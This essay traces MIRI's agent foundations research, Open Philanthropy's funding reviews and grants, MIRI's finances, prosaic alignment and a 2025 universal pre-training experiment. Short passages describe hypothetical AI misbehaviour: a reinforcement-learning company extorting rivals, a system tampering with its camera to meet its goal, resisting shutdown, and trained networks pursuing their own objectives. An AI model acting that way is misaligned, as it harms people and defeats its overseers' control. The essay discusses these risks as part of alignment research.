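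Ngo's argument shows that a subject's apparent messiness is weak evidence against a theory of it, but not that a theory is coming. Newton, Darwin and Turing succeeded in their subjects, but Ngo concedes that other subjects have resisted for just as long. Economists still cannot reliably forecast recessions two and a half centuries after Adam Smith. Ngo's examples also differ in how much they let people do. Newton's laws are enough to send a probe to Saturn. Natural selection explains why eyes exist, but nobody could use it to design one. Turing's work settled what computers can calculate, but not how to write an operating system. A theory of agents could likewise be true and still give an engineer little help in checking whether a given machine is safe.

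History is also ambiguous about whether theory or practice comes first. People who doubt theory-first research often cite the steam engine, which ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained it. Yet James Watt's major improvement, the separate condenser, owed something to his friend Joseph Black's work on heat. The example suggests that engines and experiments on heat informed each other, but MIRI's theorists of 2013 to 2016 had no comparable working system to study.

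Logical induction is the best evidence both for and against the view that good reasoning has a simple underlying structure. One criterion about traders implies consistency, calibration, the right odds on digits of π and sensible beliefs about oneself, which would be strange if good reasoning were just a collection of unrelated methods. This is the kind of unexpected compression Ngo is talking about. But the compression holds in the limit of infinite time, where every mind that meets the criterion ends up behaving well. If good reasoning is messy, the mess would be in how a mind with little time decides what to think about, and the criterion gives no guidance on that.

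### What a failure could have shown

A decade of failure on a problem such as logical counterfactuals is good evidence that the problem is not easy, but it barely helps to tell whether the problem is hard or impossible. Ten people working on the programme for ten years, a generous count for the whole period up to 2024, would have put in 100 researcher-years. Suppose that, before starting, somebody thought it equally likely that a solution takes about 50 researcher-years on average, that it takes about 500, or that none exists. If each year of work has the same chance of success, then after 100 researcher-years without a solution, the probability of the 50-year case falls from 33% to about 7%, while the 500-year case rises to 42% and impossibility to 51%.

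The real evidence is weaker than that, because the team was working on many problems. If 20 of the 100 years went to logical counterfactuals, the 50-year possibility would still have a probability of about 25%. These numbers are invented, and real research does not have a constant chance of success, since one good idea can lead to progress after a hundred years without any. A decade without results is therefore even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

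Whether a problem is hard or hopeless may not matter to a funder, because ten researchers would need 50 years to do 500 researcher-years of work.

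## 2016–2017: The funders' verdict and the money

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI without being able to tell whether its research problems were hard or hopeless, and it published its reasons at length. Those reasons and MIRI's tax filings make it possible to check the claim that the programme was underfunded and unlucky.

By 2016 Open Philanthropy accepted that the danger MIRI worried about was real. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took years to reach that view. In 2012 he had published a long critique of MIRI. Hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to give. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. These people's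 colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Its good reception surprised Karnofsky, who would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. By early 2015 he thought that nobody had clearly put more thought into these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff, but he still did not know whether MIRI's mathematics would help with them.

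### The 2016 review

Nick Beckstead led the investigation, with much of the work on the research itself done by Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme. MIRI sent them five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a program that checks proofs can reason about itself without falling into paradox.
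- *Optimal Predictors* (2015), an unfinished draft by Kosoy on a Bayesian notion of approximation.
- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims in a way that respects proofs connecting one claim to another.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on learning from patterns in past answers when new answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive.
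- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

All five belonged to highly reliable agent design. The selection leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might achieve, and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers, had contributed to.

The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It had trouble finding anyone with the right background for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which got only one outside review. The logical induction paper got none, because MIRI asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews themselves. Dewey separately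 spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress", and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. They held the second conclusion more tentatively, and some advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well. Overall the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. Open Philanthropy said its advisers' impression was that all the reviewed work together was comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

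The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years after the review, that scenario looks a good deal more likely than it did to most people in 2016, so this was the advisers' most consequential judgement. It also shows that one funder was weighing the deep learning and timelines explanations together before MIRI's programme had shrunk.

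The comparison with a graduate student is harsher than the evidence supports, because the five results were only part of MIRI's output. They sound like a terrible return only when set against all of its spending, about $1.7 million a year. MIRI had also submitted a paper on agents with reflective oracles, written with academic readers in mind, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. The result MIRI was proudest of could not be sent to outside reviewers.

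Soares had warned Open Philanthropy not to expect much from the reviews. He gave an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would call the paper on unbounded delays good, and 20% for *Inductive Coherence*. The proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that there are two natural ways to learn about mathematics, from proofs and from patterns, and that the obvious algorithm for each rules out the other. Each paper worked out one of the two, and separating them was one of the insights that led to logical induction, which does both. On this account, the reviewers had judged the proofs, which were easy, and could not see the step that mattered. But an outside funder can't pay for work whose value nobody can see. One sceptical forum commenter pointed out that if 100 hours were not enough to convince Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, the prospects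 of persuading the rest of the AI field looked grim.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects reviews of the three finished papers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares called the reviews "a very valuable record of experts' responses".

### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy settled on a grant of $500,000 to MIRI, the amount it thought would signal its attitude most clearly. It thought a case could be made for any sum from nothing up to about $1.5 million a year for two years, which is what it would have given if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. The maximum would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

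Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything were about the research. Few people were qualified to judge it, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had also just started its machine learning agenda, which Open Philanthropy thought it might come to like better. The other reasons would have applied to almost any research MIRI did. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem publicly as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention, and with bringing people into the field. It also felt it owed MIRI something for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

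It also complained that MIRI communicated in ways that had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, had little contact with universities, and had only one staff member, Taylor, with hands-on machine learning experience.

For a few weeks the review seemed to have cost MIRI more than it brought in. Near the end of its autumn 2016 fundraiser, Soares reported raising about $384,000, perhaps 35–60% of what he expected from past years. Income from everyone except Open Philanthropy was about $1.02 million, while MIRI had planned on $1.6–2 million for the year. He worried that donors were giving less because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay, or because they read the grant as a signal to do so. The tax return suggests that MIRI's income recovered. It totaled $2.36 million for 2016, or $1.86 million without the grant, which was within the planned range.

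### Dewey's ten per cent

The 2016 review gave conclusions and left most of the reasoning for later. Dewey supplied his own in 2017, writing for himself and warning that some of it was very likely wrong. He restated MIRI's case for highly reliable agent design as an argument in four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and past some point people may be unable to intervene.
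2. Without a satisfying account of how a machine should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. The designers therefore need the account before they build the machine.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying in most, maybe all, of the ways it described. But he doubted that a better theory would be useful to the people building AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a real one. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but the most he had heard in its favor was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration.

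Dewey also thought that a promising theory would have won more support among AI researchers by then. His reasoning resembles the mistake Karnofsky had just admitted, reading too much into experts' silence, except that these experts had read the papers. Dewey found their descriptions of the papers thoughtful and accurate, so they were less likely to be dismissing something they had misunderstood. Other topics MIRI had promoted, such as corrigibility, had attracted followers at universities. Dewey did find a counterexample in MIRI's decision theory, which the philosophy profession had mostly ignored even though the few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought highly of it. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, but he knew of no similar group of impressed specialists for the rest of the agenda.

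His last reason for doubt was that another approach looked better. Christiano proposed training a system on human reasoning, so that it learned to take the steps people would take or approve of. It could then reach a disastrous decision only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. The system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a crude one would predict that people disapprove of being killed. The method also uses machine learning, so it would suit the AI that engineers were building.

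Dewey gave roughly a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at all. He gave the research a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI when advanced AI first became possible, assuming the research matured and little other alignment work took place. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially learning from human reasoning, was more promising. Accounting for that other research lowered the 20% to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide decisions.

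Ten per cent still matters when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and Dewey was keen to support some of this work, partly because nobody else was likely to fund it. But it attracted fewer new researchers to the field than other safety work did, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether his doubts were mistaken.

Soares replied that he feared mistakes that look small when they are made. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the decision was still causing security holes decades later. He expected most flawed designs to fail to work, or to be obviously misaligned in ways their builders could not fix in a reasonable time, rather than to end in catastrophe. He thought AIXI was a poor precedent because it combined ideas the field was already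 using. He preferred to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and the usefulness of Bayesian reasoning in machine learning.

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano partly agreed, but thought his proposals made up for this by being concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code. He also argued that many of the difficulties in his approach would arise in MIRI's. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted Christiano's summary of the dispute, in which Christiano thought his own approach had about even odds of working and MIRI's answer was "obviously not".

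The disagreement about alternatives matters less to the verdict on agent foundations than it seems from the forum discussion. If Dewey had come to share MIRI's view that nothing else would work, his estimate would have risen from about 10% back to about 20%. To go much higher, he would have had to believe that a theory of ideal reasoning could describe real AI systems, and deep learning was making that harder to believe.

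### From the grant to the reserves

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant. Its main reason was a single review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom one of its close advisers, and the field generally, considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. The sceptic of MIRI's prospects had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next evaluation would be no more favourable. He lost, and Shulman gave the money to MIRI.

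The grant was $1.25 million a year for three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), that was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere.

The table lists this grant with the later ones. The yearly figures, in millions of dollars, come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Reserves are year-end net assets, and the next column divides them by that year's spending.

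| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves | Years of spending in reserve | Large grants and gifts announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.5 | |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 2.3 | |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 1.4 | |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 1.8 | Open Philanthropy, 0.50 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 3.6 | Open Philanthropy, 3.75 over three years; anonymous cryptocurrency investor, 1.01 |
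| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 2.4 | |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 1.4 | Open Philanthropy, 2.65 over two years |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 | Open Philanthropy, 7.70 over two years |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.4 | Same anonymous investor, 15.59; Vitalik Buterin, 4.38 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 | |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 | |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 | |

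The income column can mislead because MIRI seems to have recorded large gifts in different ways. It seems to have recorded the Open Philanthropy grants as the money arrived, since its total contributions for 2020 were smaller than the grant announced that year. But it must have recorded the anonymous gift of 2021 all at once, although it could spend at most $2.5 million of that gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Some of the reserves were therefore temporarily unavailable. Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, attached no such condition to his donation.

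### Too little in total, or too little early

The table contradicts the claim that MIRI had too little money in total. MIRI spent about $5 million in the four years that produced logical induction, and about $45 million in the eight years after that. Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's top priority in 2017, when income rose two and a half times. MIRI was limited that year by how fast it could grow, since it spent barely a third of its income. It stopped trying to expand the team in 2021 and 2022, when its reserves covered more than four years of spending, the most at any time in the table.

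MIRI's reserves fell from $19.7 million in December 2023 to $15.2 million in December 2024, and the team left in June 2024. If the team had consisted of five people costing $250,000 each, an invented figure in line with the salaries in the filings, it would have cost $1.25 million a year, about a fifth of MIRI's spending. The reserves at the end of 2024 could have paid for such a team for twelve years, if MIRI had done nothing else. Ending the team did not make MIRI's finances safer, because MIRI (2024) was unsure how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for policy work. MIRI's income was low after 2021 partly because it asked for less. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, and said the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and its reduced ambitions in alignment research had made one unnecessary.

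A better version of the claim is that the money came too late. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight people in supporting roles. MIRI spent less than $2 million that year and first spent more than $3 million in 2018, when it was recruiting mostly engineers for its newer research. If a donor had paid for nine core researchers in 2014, the theory group might have been large enough to keep its place when MIRI's interests changed.

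But MIRI had already decided to divide its research when it announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, months before the funder's decision and with about $2.5 million in reserve. The sceptical verdict also caused a large shortfall for only one year. Compared with the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered, MIRI received about $1 million less that year and $250,000 a year less afterwards. Five extra researchers for two years would have added ten researcher-years. Even if all five had worked on logical counterfactuals, under the crude model used above for hard problems they would have had about an 18% chance of solving a problem that takes 50 researcher-years on average, and about 2% if it takes 500. More money in 2013 or 2014 might have mattered more, but MIRI was spending well below its income in those years. In 2013 it spent $0.7 million and took in $1.7 million,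 so something besides donations seems to have limited its growth even then.

MIRI was not especially short of donors for an organisation of its size. Soares (2015) reported that its summer fundraiser that year, its largest until then, raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each.

### Whose view of the problem the money followed

Open Philanthropy based the size of its 2016 grant to MIRI on its opinion of MIRI's research, but the size of its grants soon stopped tracking that opinion. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' separate judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget and nearly nine times the 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy had not announced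 any change of mind about agent foundations. All of the money was general support, which MIRI could spend on whatever research it liked.

Open Philanthropy's four grants total $14.6 million, about 45% of MIRI's income from 2016 to 2021, which was roughly $32 million excluding the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021. A sceptical funder with that share would have influence but could not have closed the programme, and Open Philanthropy was increasing its support while MIRI's own leaders moved effort elsewhere.

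The funder's view mattered more for the rest of the field. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. That was $10 million a year, eight times the yearly amount of MIRI's grant that October. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In July Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, most of it for the group of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. A year earlier it had given $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. MIRI's grant was about a tenth of the yearly total that OpenAI, Montreal and MIRI received under their 2017 grants, and by then MIRI was dividing its share between agent foundations and newer work. This fraction overstates the contrast because not all of OpenAI's money went to safety. Still, grants this large to other groups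 could reduce agent foundations' share of the field even if MIRI's funding did not fall.

Wei Dai pointed out that all four advisers who judged MIRI's papers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment that used it. He also noted that Open Philanthropy does not seem to have consulted anyone with the opposite view when it considered funding OpenAI, where two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Amodei, worked. This looks like a real weakness in the process, but it is harder to say that it changed the verdict on MIRI. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the institute. Christiano was also the adviser who liked MIRI's work most.

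MIRI's finances after the programme ended also suggest that donors were backing the institute more than any one line of research. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts and a successful fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. By then MIRI had been campaigning on policy for more than two years.

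### Who left and who stayed

A programme this small might also have stalled through bad luck, because one or two unusual mathematicians went elsewhere. Authorship of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed is a rough guide to whose ideas mattered most. Garrabrant and Soares each co-authored three, counting logical induction, and Fallenstein and Taylor each co-authored two.

Three of these four stayed. MIRI's filing for 2024, in ProPublica's database, still lists Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Soares and Demski among its officers and best-paid staff. Taylor left in 2017, and Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at about the same time. Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had also worked on logical induction, joined the staff. The theory group was probably at least as strong at the end of 2017 as at the start.

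Taylor's departure did more damage to the machine learning agenda. She was the lead author of its founding paper, and a year earlier Open Philanthropy had identified her as the only person at MIRI with practical machine learning experience. The agenda was supposed to take half of MIRI's research time, but it shrank the year she left. MIRI's worst staffing loss of 2017 therefore hurt the work that was competing with agent foundations.

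The programme had earlier been lucky to have Garrabrant, who contributed to nearly all of its best work on logical uncertainty. Without him, its 2016 record would look much thinner. Relying so heavily on one person made the group fragile, but he was still there when MIRI ended the team.

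## 2016–2018: Deep learning and the relevance of ideal agents

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. It judged positions using neural networks trained on millions of examples, rather than hand-written rules. MIRI had the money and the mathematicians to continue work on its theory of ideal agents that year, but it was not obvious that the theory would ever apply to advanced AI if all of it was going to be built this way. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that it would, as did many of the people then entering AI safety.

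People who thought the theory of ideal agents was irrelevant to deep learning may have been wrong, but that belief would drive researchers away just as fast whether or not it was true. The deep learning explanation could therefore mean either that the theory was irrelevant or that it had a reputation for being irrelevant, and these claims need different evidence.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

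Paul Christiano was the adviser who liked MIRI's work most, but in November 2016 he argued that alignment researchers should focus mostly on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built by scaling up existing methods. The term "prosaic alignment" comes from this argument.

He expected engineers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever raises a numerical reward. His example was a company run by such a program, with profit as the reward. The program might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, and might also lobby governments and extort its rivals. The shareholders would gain as long as they controlled its computers and its reward. But nobody knew how to make the reward represent what the shareholders really wanted, because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate.

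Christiano thought this problem was nearly as easy to study in 2016 as it would be once the AI existed. Suppose the right solution depends on some detail of the future system, such as its architecture. A researcher can guess the most likely possibility and work on that. If it has a 25% chance, a quarter of such guesses will be right, so knowing the detail in advance would make researchers at most four times as productive.

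Christiano also thought the work was urgent. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, since fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, and that early AI was especially likely to be prosaic. Suppose prosaic AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that otherwise another kind of AI arrives later. An hour of work is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the early case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the late one, so the early case should get slightly more than half the effort despite being unlikely. Christiano himself estimated that prosaic AGI had more than a 10% chance of happening at all.

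Some researchers at MIRI replied that nobody could align such a system, and that anyone who built AGI without first understanding intelligence much better would be in deep trouble. Christiano compared this to claiming that nobody can break into a certain computer, because being sure of either claim requires ruling out every approach, including those nobody has thought of. If such a system really couldn't be aligned, he wanted strong evidence of that, since AI developers would need it before they agreed to build AI differently.

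He admitted that nobody had a method ready to try. Researchers did not know what code to write, or even which experiments to run, for the proposals he found appealing. So in 2016 prosaic alignment had produced no more results than agent foundations. But it gave newcomers something definite to think about, because the learning algorithms already existed.

Christiano's forecast about AI has held up well. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo considers it vindicated because engineers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This doesn't settle whether they can align such a system without learning anything new.

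### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

Jessica Taylor had moved in the same direction at MIRI a few months before Christiano's essay. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), she recalled that around March 2016 she came to think AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems. She wrote MIRI's machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS), with Yudkowsky and two others. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk she gave, assumes that future AGI may share many qualities with present-day machine learning and considers how people could make such a system reliably act as they intend.

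In the later book-chapter version, Taylor et al. (2020), in *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*, describe two main obstacles. It is hard to specify the right objective, and hard to prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. The agenda had eight research problems:

- Inductive ambiguity identification: a system should notice when its training examples leave a new case undecided.
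- Robust human imitation: a system should copy a person's work well even where nobody can directly score the result.
- Informed oversight: a person should be able to judge the actions of a system that knows more than the person does.
- Generalizable environmental goals: a system should pursue goals about the world itself, because a system that cares only about its camera image can succeed by tampering with the camera.
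- Conservative concepts: a system that has learned a concept from examples should stay close to typical examples when it makes new ones.
- Impact measures: a system should avoid large side effects.
- Mild optimization: a system should do a task well enough without pushing to extremes.
- Averting instrumental incentives: a system should have no reason to resist shutdown or to gather power as a means to its goal.

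Many of these problems come from the parts of the 2014 agenda about correction, low impact and learning what people value. Impact measures, for instance, restate what Soares and Fallenstein called domesticity. Those parts had seen the least progress, so the new agenda revived neglected work. But it had no section on decision theory, logical uncertainty or the Löbian obstacle, which were the core of the old programme.

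The new agenda was also theoretical. Taylor described it as work on how to use "hypothetical highly advanced machine learning systems" safely. Researchers could study most of the eight problems with pencil and paper, assuming a powerful learner without specifying how it worked inside. MIRI was thus trying out new assumptions more than a new method.

By mid-2017 Taylor had stopped working on the problems. She announced this in a personal statement, stressing that she was not speaking for MIRI or for the others who had worked on the agenda. One person's decision to stop is weak evidence about whether the problems were worth solving.

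What MIRI did next is better evidence. It let its machine-learning agenda shrink and put its new money into looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent. If its leaders had concluded that neural networks made the old theory irrelevant, they would probably have used that money to replace Taylor and expand the agenda. Ngo's understanding is that MIRI justified trying to build AGI on other foundations by its belief that prosaic AGI could not be aligned. MIRI's leaders seem to have agreed with their critics that deep learning and the theory fitted badly together, but concluded that they should give up deep learning rather than the theory.

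### The argument for irrelevance

The critics' reasoning has four steps:

1. Engineers do not design the reasoning inside a neural network. They choose its size and layout, its data and a measure of error, and gradient descent does the rest.
2. A network that comes out of this process need not reason as an ideal agent would.
3. Theorems about ideal reasoners hold only for reasoners that meet the theorems' assumptions.
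4. The theorems therefore place no limits on the AI that engineers will actually build.

This is a good argument against using agent foundations as a blueprint, but MIRI replied that it had never offered one. In 2015 Soares described the research as guided by the question of what people would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, even with unlimited computing power and data, the designers of the diamond-making machine could not write down a goal that keeps referring to diamond when the machine's picture of physics changes. Because the problem remains in this simpler case, it probably isn't specific to any particular kind of AI. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2018 dialogue about rocket scientists who study cannonballs that would circle the Earth forever. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, but people who can't work out that simple orbit aren't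 ready to plan a flight there.

This reply addresses the objection that engineers don't use the programme's results, but it also makes failure hard to recognise. If theorists never meant their work to apply directly, its lack of applications is not evidence against it. One critic in a forum discussion compared agent foundations to string theory, which concerns energies that physicists cannot reach in experiments. The critic thought that agent foundations researchers use people and existing AI systems mainly as examples to fit their models to, and make no testable predictions about them. When a researcher in the field replied that he wanted a general theory of agency that would make testable predictions about current systems, the critic asked to see the predictions. The researcher also said that few of his colleagues worked by reasoning about idealised superintelligence.

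Engineers who train a system can also make use of an ideal theory. AlphaGo combined its trained networks with a cut-down version of Shannon's tree. The networks picked out promising moves and evaluated the positions where the search stopped. But combining theory and training is much easier in Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner, than for an AI that acts in the world at large, where nobody has a comparable ideal.

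Whether a theorem's assumptions fit neural networks depends on the theorem. The Löbian obstacle arises for a machine that acts only on what it can prove. A neural network does not work that way, so the obstacle in its original form does not affect it. The logical induction criterion applies to any reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including a neural network. But it rules out only unlimited profits over unlimited time, so an engineer learns almost nothing from it.

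Some of the programme's problems apply better to trained networks than to the hand-written programs people had in mind in 2014. In 2014, a prisoner's dilemma against one's exact copy was mostly a puzzle. Today an AI company runs many copies of one network at once, and what one copy does in a given situation is very good evidence of what the others will do. Gradient descent is also the kind of search that Demski and Garrabrant worried about under the heading of subsystem alignment. In 2019 Garrabrant and four co-authors, led by Evan Hubinger, developed the problem into an account of how training might produce a network that pursues its own objective. This became a standard worry in prosaic alignment.

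The critics were right about most of the theorems from 2013 to 2016, but they were too quick to extend their conclusion to all of the programme's questions.

### Theory for systems built without one

Ngo has a different reply, which he gives in *What just happened?* He thinks both Christiano and MIRI saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a means of building a safe AGI from scratch. If that were its only use, engineers who built AGI some other way would have no need of it. But they could build a network with no theory and then use a theory to align it. Ngo blames the confusion partly on the term "prosaic alignment", which can mean aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic means. The two meanings separate as follows:

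| How engineers build the AI | Align it with known machine-learning methods | Align it with a theory of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| By scaling up known methods | What most people now call prosaic alignment | Ngo's proposal |
| From a theory of intelligence | Hardly anyone proposes this | How, in Ngo's reading, both MIRI and Christiano pictured the use of theory |

Ngo adds that engineers apply alignment techniques throughout training, so building and aligning are not separate stages. A theory could therefore be useful at any point in the process.

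Ngo's distinction is sound. A theory can apply to something nobody designed, as physiology applies to the human body. But doctors could use physiology only once it described real bodies. Ngo says he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks, but he does not point to a technique that anyone has used on one. His proposal can work only if trained networks are similar enough to the agents in the theory that results about those agents also apply to the networks.

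Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a trained system will try to get reward. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to Christiano's 2016 essay on the grounds that reward only adjusts a system during training and is not what the trained system aims for. Christiano agreed that a system that gets high reward in training need not be trying to get reward. Experiments are needed to find out what kind of system a network has become, and two from 2025 bear on this question.

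### Training on data from random programs

No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but a computer can generate roughly the kind of data that the predictor expects, and a network can learn to predict that data. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained this way come to approximate the ideal predictor. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether what these networks learn carries over to real text.

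Bloem uses an old joke about monkeys to explain how a network could learn something useful from random data. A monkey at a typewriter will eventually type Shakespeare, but it has to hit every letter correctly by luck. A monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is shorter than the text because English has patterns that a program can exploit. Passing random input through random programs therefore produces data full of patterns, some of which are common to many sources.

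The mathematics makes this exact. Let *m* be a mixture of many possible data sources, and suppose the true source *p* is among them with weight *w*. Then *m*(*x*) ≥ *w* · *p*(*x*) for every sequence *x*, since *p* is one of the terms that add up to *m*. Someone who predicts with *m* when the truth is *p* loses, on average over the whole sequence,

Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/*w*) bits.

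If the true source has a weight of 1/1024 in the mixture, the predictor loses at most 10 bits more than it would by predicting from that source directly, however long the sequence is. Over a million characters, that is at most 0.00001 bits per character. Every source in the mixture has a similar bound that depends on its weight, so the predictor does well on long sequences whichever source produced them. The no-free-lunch theorem states that no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Bloem's argument avoids this result by assuming that some computation, with some randomness, produced the data.

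In his experiment he passed sequences of 512 random or constant characters through small recurrent networks with random weights. He fed some of the output through more random networks to build up more structure. He then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. He tested them on Wikipedia, a German book from 1901, JavaScript code and the Linux source code, without having trained them on any real text.

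A network that had learned nothing would score 8 bits per character, and lower is better. Bloem also compared his transformers with a Markov model, which predicts each character by counting what followed the previous few characters in the same passage. On the real data, the transformers did substantially better than the Markov model, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. He also trained one transformer further on Wikipedia or Linux code. It reached its best level about a million examples sooner than a network trained from scratch, though both ended up at nearly the same level. That comparison doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences used in the earlier training, which is reasonable only if many later tasks benefit from that training.

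The transformers did worse on simple artificial test sets, and on most of them they could not beat the Markov model. Bloem's models failed, for example, to solve a puzzle made of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse, over and over, which a good predictor should learn quickly. He concedes that calling his method universal is "a slight overstatement", since he could not sample from the ideal mixture or even from a very broad class of programs.

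The experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary language models. Bloem trained his networks to imitate something close to Solomonoff's predictor, so it isn't very surprising that they moved towards it, whereas language models learn from human writing. Bloem does report a hint that the two kinds of training are related, because training on Wikipedia or Linux code also improved prediction on his other data sets. He suggests that such varied text roughly approximates the ideal mixture. The researcher who answered the string theory comparison cited Bloem's result as some evidence for viewing language models this way, but called the connection very loose. Others have taken up the work, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites Bloem alongside a new paper on pretraining by self-play with no data.

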